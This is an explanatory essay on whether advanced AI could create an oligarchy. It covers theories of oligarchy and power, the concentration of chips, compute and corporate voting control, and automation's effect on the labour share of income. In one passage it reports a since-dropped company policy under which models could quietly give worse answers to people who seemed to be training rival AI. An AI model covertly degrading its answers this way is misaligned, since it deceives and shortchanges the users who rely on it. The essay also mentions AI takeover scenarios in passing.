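# Could advanced AI lead to an oligarchy, and what would that do to human purpose?

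## What is an AI-enabled oligarchy, and what is meant by human purpose?

An oligarchy is rule by a small group whose power rests on resources that other people lack and cannot take away. In an AI-enabled oligarchy, the decisive resource is control of highly capable artificial intelligence. The group might consist of company owners, government officials, or both. Worry about this outcome has grown with general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. Part of the worry is political, since a few people could end up deciding for everyone else. The rest is about what would be left for other people to do that they would find worthwhile.

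As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that carry out long tasks alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and write most of the code at the leading companies that build them. This matters for power because large projects have always needed many willing people, any of whom can refuse, leak, strike or quit. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. An AI that does a day's skilled work unattended can already partly replace such people, so who controls it is now a practical question.

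### Oligarchy before AI

Aristotle, in *Politics*, sorted governments by how many people rule and whose interest they serve. One person, a few or many can govern for the common good, but each arrangement has a corrupt version in which the rulers serve themselves. Oligarchy is the corrupt version of aristocracy, or rule by a few for the common good. The rich are few nearly everywhere, but Aristotle thought that a government in which they ruled would be an oligarchy even if they were the majority, because they would hold power "by reason of their wealth".

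A definition of AI-enabled oligarchy should keep the point about resources but drop the one about selfishness, because a small group with unchallengeable control of AI would still be an oligarchy even if it governed kindly. Whether that kindness would be enough to preserve human purpose is one of the harder questions.

A few people can come to rule through organisation as well as wealth. The sociologist Robert Michels was active from 1902 to 1907 in the German Social Democratic Party, the world's first socialist party with a million members, and he saw a movement devoted to equality acquire its own rulers. In *Oligarchy*, he attributed this to practical necessity. Workers are defenceless alone, so they organise. Ten thousand members cannot meet to debate every dispute, so they appoint delegates. The delegates' work becomes complicated and requires some knowledge of law and skill in negotiation,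 so the party trains specialists (the Social Democrats had a school for this in Berlin from 1906). By then, ordinary members see summary reports and have no real way to check what the specialists do, so control can shift to those at the top without anyone cheating or changing a rule.

The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* quotes his summary of his argument: "Who says organization says oligarchy." He thought this was an iron law, but he based it mainly on the history of one party and its sister unions. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) grants him "at least a tendency" in large parties, which seems about right. Even a tendency matters here. It requires no bad intent or great wealth, only work that most people cannot follow, and the inner workings of an AI company or a classified government project are much harder to follow than a union's accounts.

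The political scientist Jeffrey Winters uses the word more narrowly. In the FORO interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), he distinguishes oligarchs from elites. Elites are all the people with far more power than the average citizen, including elected presidents, Gandhi and the heads of drug cartels. Oligarchs are the people whose power comes from concentrated wealth rather than from votes. They may disagree about everything else, but they share the aim of wealth defence, which means protecting their fortunes from redistribution, and they hire lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to do it. They don't have to govern. In what Winters calls a civil oligarchy, with the United States as his main case, the very rich mostly leave office to others and focus on keeping their taxes low.

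*Billionaires Oligarchy within*, a review of Winters's book in La Vie des idées, objects that by this standard every country with rich people would count as an oligarchy. The reviewer prefers the term "oligarchic elements" where the wealthy have only won control of their own tax bills. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to talk about degrees of oligarchy.

AI also makes Winters's distinction between oligarchs and elites harder to maintain. Winters would class an official with little wealth who commands a state's AI systems as a member of the elite. But he singled out wealth because it gives power that does not depend on other people's approval. If the AI systems will carry out the official's orders whatever the public, the army or the civil service thinks, the official has that kind of power too.

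### Three grades of concentration

**Market concentration** is the mildest grade. A few firms dominate the supply of AI but remain subject to law and elections. For example, three companies might sell nearly all the AI that a country's hospitals, banks and schools use. They could charge what they like until parliament passed a law letting customers switch easily, which they would obey. Even at this grade, firms can do real harm. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most troubling where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or get a review. A rival product does not solve these problems if it is an option only in theory.

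**Political capture** is the next grade up. Elections and courts continue, but a few people make the decisions that matter. Ten years later in the same imagined country, one company's profits supply most of the tax revenue, and its models produce the economic forecasts that ministers read. Voters vote the government out over unemployment. The new ministers announce a tax on AI, receive a forecast that it would ruin the country, and drop the plan within months, all without anyone breaking the law.

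**Extreme power concentration** means that a handful of people can make all important decisions and nobody can remove them. For example, seven people might control the AI systems that run the army, the police, the tax office and the factories, and stop holding elections. If citizens called a general strike, production would continue because machines already do the work.

There is no sharp boundary between capture of a government and oligarchy. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which a company named Apex AI automates its own research in 2029, and a fearful US government brings the whole industry into a council of officials and executives. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president tries to block an Apex merger, but the proposal is quietly dropped after the council's economic models predict collapse. By 2035, the executives could seize the council outright but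 have no need to, since their systems already draft its proposals and filter its information. One could argue for several dates at which capture became oligarchy, and the useful test is whether anyone could still have reversed the arrangement by trying.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for the top grade: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, they use "power" to mean the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over other people's resistance. 80,000 Hours defines the top grade more briefly, as a small number of people ending up able to make all of the important decisions about the future.

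These definitions mostly cover the same cases, but they differ on a group that could decide everything and chooses to leave people alone. That group fits the 80,000 Hours wording but arguably not the Stead and Hobbs wording, since it has not yet used its power against anyone. It is the awkward case for a question about purpose, so a definition ought to include it. The definition ought to include entrenchment too, because rulers whom people can throw out next year are a much smaller problem. The 80,000 Hours definition is also hard to meet. No institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a coup in one country would be only a step towards meeting it.

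### Where power comes from

Money alone would not put seven people in charge of everything. In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and traces it to four sources.

- Ideological power comes from the human need for ultimate meaning and for shared norms and rituals. Churches have it, and so do nationalist movements.
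- Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume things.
- Military power is organised physical violence.
- Political power is the regulation of a territory: laying down its rules and judging its disputes.

Mann treats the four as partly independent, and none of them alone determines how a society is organized. A billionaire may lose an election, for example. But people who hold one kind of power can use it to gain the others. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff retells one of Mann's examples. In a run of battles between 1302 and 1315, foot soldiers with spears beat nobles on horseback. Nobles who had guarded their land with their own weapons now needed a standing army, and therefore the state. Merchants wanted protection and new markets, so they lent the state the money to raise troops. Their economic power thus became military power, which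 strengthened the state, and the state in turn protected property.

Mann's treatment of science suggests that AI is not a fifth source of power. He argues, using nuclear power as his example, that science has hugely increased what humans can do together but gives scientists little power over other people, because it serves those who hold the other sources. AI looks similar in that respect, but its uses are broader, since the same models can write propaganda, do paid work, help direct weapons and process benefit claims. The forms of disempowerment that Stead and Hobbs list (political, economic, military, and control over what people know and believe) match Mann's sources almost one for one. The four sources have long been partly independent, which has protected people from whoever dominated one of them. A group with much better AI than everyone else could plausibly gain power through all four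 at once.

### What the subject is not

An AI-enabled oligarchy has people at the top, whereas in the best-known AI disaster story, AI systems pursue their own goals and take power from humans altogether. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the two overlap, since many scenarios involve some of both, and the capabilities that would let an AI overpower a government would also help a person who controlled that AI. It still helps to study the two separately, because only people have heirs, rivals and shareholders.

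Ordinary people can also lose influence without an oligarchy arising. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes humanity losing control of economies, cultures and states that no longer need human participation, without anyone coordinating to take power. Eventually, there may be no human in charge.

Oligarchy is also different from inequality, though people confuse the two and each contributes to the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, puts the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits under a single heading. The world is very unequal now, yet power is fairly spread out. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue when 80,000 Hours did the calculation, took in the equivalent of about 0.6% of world output. Conversely, the 80,000 Hours briefing accepts that AI might make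 most people materially better off than the richest are today, if the powerful allowed it, while leaving most people no say in anything.

The discussion of oligarchy assumes operator alignment, which means that an AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. No developer can yet guarantee this, but assuming it isolates the danger that comes from people. If harm remains even when the machines obey perfectly, then making them obey is not a full solution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also includes cases in which the technology behaves just as its operators intend. It adds that concentrated influence does not by itself prove catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the usual corrections fail.

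Assuming that the AI is perfectly obedient may make seizing power look somewhat easier than it is. As 80,000 Hours notes, a would-be ruler who suspects that the AI might turn on them has a reason to hold back.

### Purpose, contribution and domination

Purpose here means a person's sense of having aims worth pursuing and of mattering to something beyond themselves. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what produces that sense. Contribution means doing something that others need or value and would miss if nobody did it. The two often go together, but a person can have one without the other. A night cleaner in a hospital may contribute a great deal and feel no purpose in the work, and a devoted follower of a useless cause can have a strong sense of purpose.

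That second case deserves some suspicion. If Mann is right that ideological power draws on the need for meaning, rulers can supply purpose as well as destroy it, so a population's sense of purpose does not prove that all is well.

Aristotle already connected rule by a few with a loss of this kind. He wrote that public offices are posts of honour, so if the same people always hold them, everyone else goes without honour. He also held that a state exists for the sake of a good life, and that a share in the state should go to those who contribute most to it. But his best state would have denied citizenship to manual labourers, because he thought their way of life left no room for virtue. One can accept his link between taking part in government and living well without accepting that exclusion.

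Domination is subjection to a power that can interfere with one's life at will, even if it never does. A tenant is dominated in this sense if her landlord can evict her tomorrow without giving a reason. Even if he likes her and has no plan to evict her, she is careful about what she says to him and hesitates to plant fruit trees. A small group of rulers whom nobody could remove would put people in the same position, however generous the rulers were, whereas a machine that takes over someone's job does not.

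## How concentrated is control of advanced AI today?

Some companies design and manufacture the chips needed for AI models, others fill data centres with them, and a frontier developer (a company or state project that builds the most capable models of the day) trains the models there. Control is much more concentrated at some of these stages than at others, and an organisation with a small share of the market can still have a lot of power if nobody else can do the same job.

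### From chips to customers

The AI supply chain is most concentrated at its start. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in mid-2025. That figure covers all chips made to other companies' designs, including cheap parts for cars, so it probably understates TSMC's share of AI chips. Chip design is somewhat less concentrated, since Google and Amazon have their own AI chips, but they rely on TSMC to make them.

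A chipmaker's power comes mostly from its ability to withhold chips. TSMC could stall the whole AI industry by stopping deliveries, but it has little say over how customers use the chips they already have. TSMC is also vulnerable itself, because it depends on ASML to service its chipmaking machines.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own data centres that hold a large part of the world's AI computing capacity. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, has also built its own. Ownership is an imperfect measure of control, because owners rent out much of this capacity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does much of its computing on chips that belong to Amazon and Google. It chooses what to run on those chips, but depends on the two companies to renew the lease.

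Few organisations can afford to train frontier AI models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new one in the billions of dollars. Universities produced many of the ideas behind these models, but he thinks they are now essentially shut out of the best systems.

The companies in different layers also own parts of one another. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) examines what critics call circular financing, in which, for example, a cloud company invests in a developer that then spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. Amazon and Google both hold Anthropic shares. Google is also Anthropic's supplier and direct competitor, so counting rivals slightly overstates how much competition there is.

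Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that three developers accounted for 88% of business use of language models: Anthropic with 40%, OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. The estimate covers only use through an API, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. It excludes consumers and office workers who type into a chatbot. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's first place, though less so about the combined share.

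Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The top three firms in Menlo's figures alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That is high for such a young industry, but plenty of ordinary industries, such as mobile networks, are in the same range, and phone companies are not usually seen as ruling society. The shares can also change quickly, because a business can often switch models by changing a small part of its software.

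### Who decides inside the companies

Market shares count each company as a single actor, so they don't show how many people are in control. Control depends on who can appoint the board and outvote everyone else, and at most of the leading American developers, very few people can.

Musk controls SpaceX through his shares. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes two classes of stock. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board, and Musk has enough of these shares to control that election and every other matter that needs shareholder approval. In effect, no one can dismiss him as chief executive without his consent.

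Larry Page and Sergey Brin have similar control over Alphabet, Google's parent company. Together they hold 52% of the votes while owning less than 11% of the company, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder resolution published by PRI, a network of investors. Although they no longer run Google day to day, the other shareholders cannot outvote them.

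Investors put a similar proposal to Meta in May 2026. *Meta AGM Results* records that it failed, with 26.5% of the vote. Mark Zuckerberg has about 3.42 billion votes, or about 61% of the total, which is about 5.62 billion based on the attendance Meta reported to the securities regulator. If he voted against the proposal, as he presumably did, roughly four-fifths of the votes that other people cast were in favour.

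OpenAI grew out of a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still oversees it. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft owns 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). OpenAI has had to disclose less than its listed rivals because it submitted its share-sale documents confidentially, as *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June. Around the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AI should be spread widely and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (Business Today, 2026).

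OpenAI also shows how formal control can fail. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff. This gave employees an informal veto, which will weaken if AI takes over more of their work.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It has five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out as follows.

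| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Most matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
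| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of a majority of the board | No |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. The founders' share outvotes the public however many Class A shares exist. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic warns, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

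But the trust, rather than the founders, controls the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. In principle, the trustees could replace most of the directors, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive.

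Outsiders can't easily tell how strong this check is. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, points out that the trust agreement is not public, and infers that it probably lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust in some way. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they answer mainly to one another. The trust's influence also depends on filling its board seats. Before the listing, it was entitled to four of the seven seats but had filled only three, so the board was evenly split between the trust's directors and the others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote.

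The share listing also let Anthropic skip some of the usual safeguards. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company", whose committee for nominating directors need not be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee.

There is a reasonable case for these arrangements. A company that answers to ordinary shareholders would find it hard to hold back a profitable product that might be dangerous, and Anthropic says it wants to be free to do so. Founder control is also common outside AI. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors keep buying these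 shares, and those in technology companies have done well on average.

But insulation from shareholders protects reckless leaders as much as careful ones. Shareholders also represent the public poorly, so giving them back their votes would do little for people who own no shares. By a rough count of the founders, trustees and directors with decisive votes, about two dozen people formally control Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

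### The Anthropic share listing

Anthropic sold shares for $83 each in its initial public offering. They began trading on 19 November 2026, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, beating the record SpaceX had set in June.

That evening, a claim began to circulate widely that Anthropic's founders and employees were now worth more than the poorest third of American households combined. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) traces it to a chart by Steven Rattner, a financier who ran President Obama's car industry task force. In the chart, about 5,300 people hold $433 billion, while about 45 million households hold $432 billion.

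Rattner's figure for Anthropic is about right. The seven founders own about 240 million shares each, worth a combined $163 billion at the closing price. According to Cameron's reading of the company's filing, employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus other awards equivalent to 1.1 billion shares. These are worth roughly $277 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising the options. The total of $440 billion is within 2% of Rattner's figure. The smaller figure of $232 billion in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) excludes the founders and is about what employees' holdings were worth at the offering price.

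The household figure is harder to check. The Federal Reserve's quarterly wealth accounts give a total for the bottom half of households ($4.3 trillion in mid-2026) but none for the bottom third, so the $432 billion must come from other data or an estimate. It implies an average of $9,600 per household, which is plausible. It is also a net figure, so a family that owes more than it owns counts as negative and offsets the savings of others. This makes the combined wealth of the poor an odd basis for comparison, because someone with $100 and no debts has a higher net worth than a great many indebted households combined.

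The claim was true for about a day, until the shares fell 8.5% on 20 November and took the Anthropic total down to about $396 billion. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives "closer to $350 billion" at a price of $88, but scaling Rattner's figure down to that price gives about $392 billion. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares. Without those shares, even the first day's total would have been about $300 billion.

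The comparison is roughly right, but it is better evidence that the poorest third own little than that Anthropic's staff own much of the country's wealth. The richest 1% of American households had $60.3 trillion in mid-2026, about 140 times the Anthropic total.

Wealth is a poor guide to who controls AI. Most of the 5,300 people who hold a special class of stock are now rich but have almost no say, because that stock carries votes on only a few matters. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote, whereas oligarchs in Winters's sense would lose their power along with their fortunes. A tax on large fortunes, the usual remedy for oligarchy, would therefore barely reduce the founders' control.

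### What the public cannot use

AI developers have better models than the ones they sell. After training and testing a model, a developer usually uses it internally before anyone outside the company sees it. The version it then sells has filters that block some requests, and customers can use only as much as they can pay for. Staff may be able to use a version with fewer filters and run many more copies. Even a short delay before release can therefore matter if the model is good at something like finding security holes or improving AI.

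The delay may now grow at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This limits the company's own use of its models, but only for a short time.

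The pause may well be the right decision, since a model that helps people attack computer systems is more dangerous when a million people can use it than when a few thousand can. But it keeps the strongest abilities with the people who already have the most power over AI, and who also decide when the filters are good enough. Konwinski, who accepts that advanced AI could be used for cyberattacks and biological weapons, calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do their best work only if a few private companies allow it.

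His example is an Anthropic policy under which its models could give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing AI, without telling them. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could object only because they had found out about the policy, and a customer who gets a subtly worse answer normally won't know.

Konwinski's remedy is a publicly supported research centre with enough computing power to work on frontier models. He concedes it could not match the largest companies' budgets, so it would narrow the gap in knowledge more than the gap in power.

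### Where this falls on the three grades

A good deal of evidence suggests that control of advanced AI is less concentrated than the most pessimistic accounts claim. More than a billion people use AI, and much of it is cheap or free. Stanford University's *AI Index* found that the price of using a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Companies with a secure monopoly rarely cut prices that much. Several developers compete at or near the frontier, and models that anyone can download are some months behind.

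Competition among AI developers protects people more as customers than as citizens. A hospital can switch developers if one raises its prices or refuses its business, but citizens have no vote in any of these companies, and rivals facing the same pressures may all make the same choice. Wide use is even weaker evidence than competition that control is dispersed, because a billion people can depend on a service without having any influence over it. The more they depend on it, the more losing access would hurt them.

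Control of advanced AI today is best described as market concentration, the mildest of the three grades. These companies still have to obey courts, regulators and tax authorities, and voters can still hurt them. Herbst counts 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten American states in November 2026. The industry had won one of them by the next day, when most results were in. The measures were about land, water and electricity bills and gave voters no say over what the models do, but an industry that had captured politics would probably not have lost so badly.

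Control is already much more concentrated inside the companies. At SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, one or two people can win any ordinary shareholder vote, and other investors cannot remove them. That is tolerable as long as a company's founder has to obey the law like anyone else. It would be much more serious if the company became so important that a government no longer dared to enforce the law against it.

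## Would replacing human work move most income and wealth to a few owners?

Most people live on what they earn by working, and far fewer live on income from what they own. Economists use the word capital for things people own that help produce something else, such as factories, lorries and data centres. An AI model running on chips is capital too, even when it does a bookkeeper's job, so the money a business spends on it goes mostly to owners.

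Suppose an accounting firm pays ten bookkeepers $60,000 a year each, then replaces eight of them with an AI service that costs $50,000 a year. The firm saves $430,000 a year, which its owners at first keep as profit. If the AI developer has no serious rivals, it can raise its price and take most of the saving. If other accounting firms buy the same service and compete for clients, fees fall and the clients benefit. The eight bookkeepers gain only if they own shares in one of these companies or buy accounting services themselves.

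If this happened throughout the economy, it would lower the labour share, the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. Incomes would probably become more unequal, because people differ much less in their ability to work than in what they own. The hours in a day limit how much anyone can work, but one person can own many data centres and leave them to a child. In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel give figures for the United States. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth after debts. Among the poorer half, about half of all wealth is property, usually their own homes, which may add nothing to an automated economy if, for example, the property is an ageing house in Kansas City.

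### How the labour share can fall while wages rise

Economists often describe how labour and capital combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. The number r describes how easily capital and labour can replace each other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable. When r is below zero, production requires both, as with hammers and hands. "Constant elasticity" means that the ease of replacement stays the same however much capital there is.

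If competition makes employers pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to output, the labour share is (1 − a)L^r divided by the expression in square brackets. The wage is the labour share times output, divided by L.

If a = 0.4 and K = L = 1, output is 1, the labour share is 60% and the wage is 0.6. If K then rises to 100 while the number of workers stays the same, and r = 0.5, the brackets contain 0.4 × √100 + 0.6 = 4.6, and output is 4.6² = 21.16. The labour share falls to 0.6 / 4.6, or about 13%, but that smaller share of a larger output gives a wage of 2.76, which is 4.6 times what it was.

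With r = −1, the brackets contain 0.4 / 100 + 0.6 = 0.604, so output is 1 / 0.604 = 1.66. The labour share rises to about 99%, and the wage is 2.7 times what it was.

| | Output | Labour share | Wage | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (K = 1) | 1 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| K = 100, r = −1 | 1.66 | 99% | 1.64 | 0.01 |
| K = 100, r = 0.5 | 21.2 | 13% | 2.76 | 18.4 |
| K = 100, r = 1 | 40.6 | 1.5% | 0.60 | 40.0 |

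A falling labour share therefore does not necessarily mean falling living standards. Workers are better off at r = 0.5, where their share collapses, than at r = −1, where they get nearly all the income. At r = −1, owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn far less in total, because capital has become so abundant that hardly anyone will pay to use it.

Inequality can still grow enormously while everyone gets richer. Suppose the poorer half of the population earns 20% of all wages and, judging by stock ownership, 1% of capital income. At r = 0.5, their income rises nearly sixfold, but their share of national income falls from 12% to 3.5%. The share going to the richest 1%, who receive 54% of capital income, rises from 22% to 47%, not counting their salaries.

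Adding capital never lowers the wage in this formula. But machines can also learn tasks that only people could do before, which is more like a rise in a. If a doubles to 0.8 while K and L stay at 1, output is still 1 but the wage drops from 0.6 to 0.2. With r = 0.5, capital would have to grow about twelvefold before the wage recovered. Workers could therefore be worse off for many years, even if the economy eventually makes them richer. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue that studies of technology and inequality have focused too much on wages, since the gains from automation also go to owners of capital.

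### When AI can do the whole job

In the bottom row of the table, where r = 1, output rises fortyfold but the wage stays the same. Employers can always use machines instead of workers, so workers cannot claim a share of the growth.

The cost of the machine then caps the wage. A law firm will not pay a translator $40 for an hour's work if an AI can do it equally well for $2. When the AI's cost falls to 50 cents, the translator can charge no more than that. Whether anyone could live on that wage depends on other prices. Software, legal advice and films might become almost free, but land would not, and electricity could become more expensive if data centres outbid households for it. A translator could then afford plenty of entertainment but not a flat. The formula does not capture this problem because it has only one good, so a wage of 0.6 always buys the same amount.

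### The argument that owners will take nearly everything

There is a good argument that capital will, by default, matter more than ever after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Some people who expect AGI say instead that money will stop mattering once machines can make plenty of everything.

The argument is that AI would let money buy talent, which it does poorly today. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX existed, and it had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still got far ahead. Very good engineers are rare, outsiders struggle to recognise them, and many won't work for whoever pays most. With AI, anyone who can pay for enough chips could run a thousand copies of the best engineer. An investor could start hundreds of companies without finding a single founder. Newcomers have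 often beaten rich incumbents because they had talent that money could not buy. They would lose that advantage, and those who already had capital would keep their lead.

This argument seems incomplete, because cheap talent also helps someone with a good idea and $10,000, who could afford a whole team. For the rich to own a growing share of wealth, they have to save a larger share of their income than others do or earn a better return on their savings.

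Trammell and Patel give reasons to expect both. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built up more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose, so the growth in inequality corrected itself. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States, meaning that r in the formula has been below zero.

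Advanced AI and robotics would push r above zero and remove the correction. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save more and earn higher returns, as they do now, the gap would keep widening until nearly everything belonged to the most patient of those who were richest at the start, or to their heirs.

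They argue in part that the best investments are closed to ordinary people. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. When a company's value lies in secret technology, small investors can't judge what it is worth, while large ones can pay for their own investigation. Their example was xAI, which nobody could hold directly in an ordinary retirement account. Anyone can now buy shares in xAI's owner, SpaceX, or in Anthropic, but both companies grew enormously before they listed, so the public can share only in later growth.

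The same reasoning applies between countries. Poor countries have been catching up by combining their underused workers with imported machines and methods. A robot factory would not need those workers and could be built anywhere. Natural resources would be a poor substitute for labor as a source of income, since they account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

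Trammell and Patel do not predict when any of this will happen. They also accept that wages might be very high in absolute terms after full automation, even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

### Why the labour share might not collapse

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that labour's share will go to zero from the claim that a global tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. This is useful because someone can accept that most income will go to capital and still think another tax would work better.

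People often doubt that work will lose its value because of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why countries trade. Suppose that in an hour, an AI running on one rack of chips can review 100 contracts or answer 20 customer calls, while a person can review one contract or answer two calls. The AI is better at both. But using the rack for a call means giving up five contract reviews, while a person who takes a call gives up only half a review. If racks are scarce, it makes sense to use them for contracts and have people answer the phone.

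However, comparative advantage does not guarantee a good wage. If an hour on the rack is worth $1,000 in contract work, a call answered by AI costs $50, and a person answering two calls an hour could earn up to $100. If racks become so plentiful that an hour costs $1, a call costs five cents and the person can earn at most ten cents an hour. People could still do useful work, but they couldn't live on the pay. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some tasks after the tractor arrived, but farms replaced them anyway. The argument that comparative advantage will protect wages therefore depends on chips and energy staying scarce relative to what people want AI to do, and companies are spending heavily to increase the supply of both.

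Bottlenecks are a stronger reason for optimism. AI might design drugs a hundred times faster, but if only nurses can run the trials, the number of nurses limits the number of new drugs, and nurses' pay rises. This is the r = −1 case. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share could rise while such bottlenecks last. They doubt any will last forever, because the more employers have to pay nurses, the more profitable it becomes to build a machine that replaces them. That seems right, but it doesn't show how soon the machines would arrive, and several decades of rising pay would matter a great deal to the nurses.

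People value some services partly because a human provides them. Many parents would want a human teacher, and a robot's concert is not quite the same as a person's. If people kept spending a tenth of their income on services that only humans could provide, labour's share of income could not fall much below a tenth. In an economy forty times larger, a tenth would still be about seven times what workers earned at the start. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises a related reply from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines took over farming. Thompson also thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI will be powerful enough to dominate the economy while property law stays the same.

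History supports Thompson on farming, although people who left the land moved into work that machines could not yet do. Trammell and Patel respond to the point about human services that machines don't need to take every job. It is enough if customers consider the machine's version a close substitute, so that they don't shift their spending to human versions as machine-made goods become plentiful. Nobody knows how people with forty times today's income would spend it. Who receives the income also matters, because if a few thousand families had most of the money, people who provide services would mostly be serving those families.

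### Who would get the gains

Competition could pass much of the benefit to customers. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, rather than to the engineers or owners. The price of using AI has fallen steeply, which also suggests that customers could get much of the benefit. This is a good reason to doubt that AI developers in particular will end up with everything.

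Competition between AI developers may lower prices, but that is only a weak reason to think that the gains will be widely shared. Low prices help people in proportion to what they can spend, so someone who loses a salary may still be worse off even if everything costs half as much. And if competition erodes the developers' profits, some of the money will go to the few owners of the things AI needs, such as chip factories, power stations and land.

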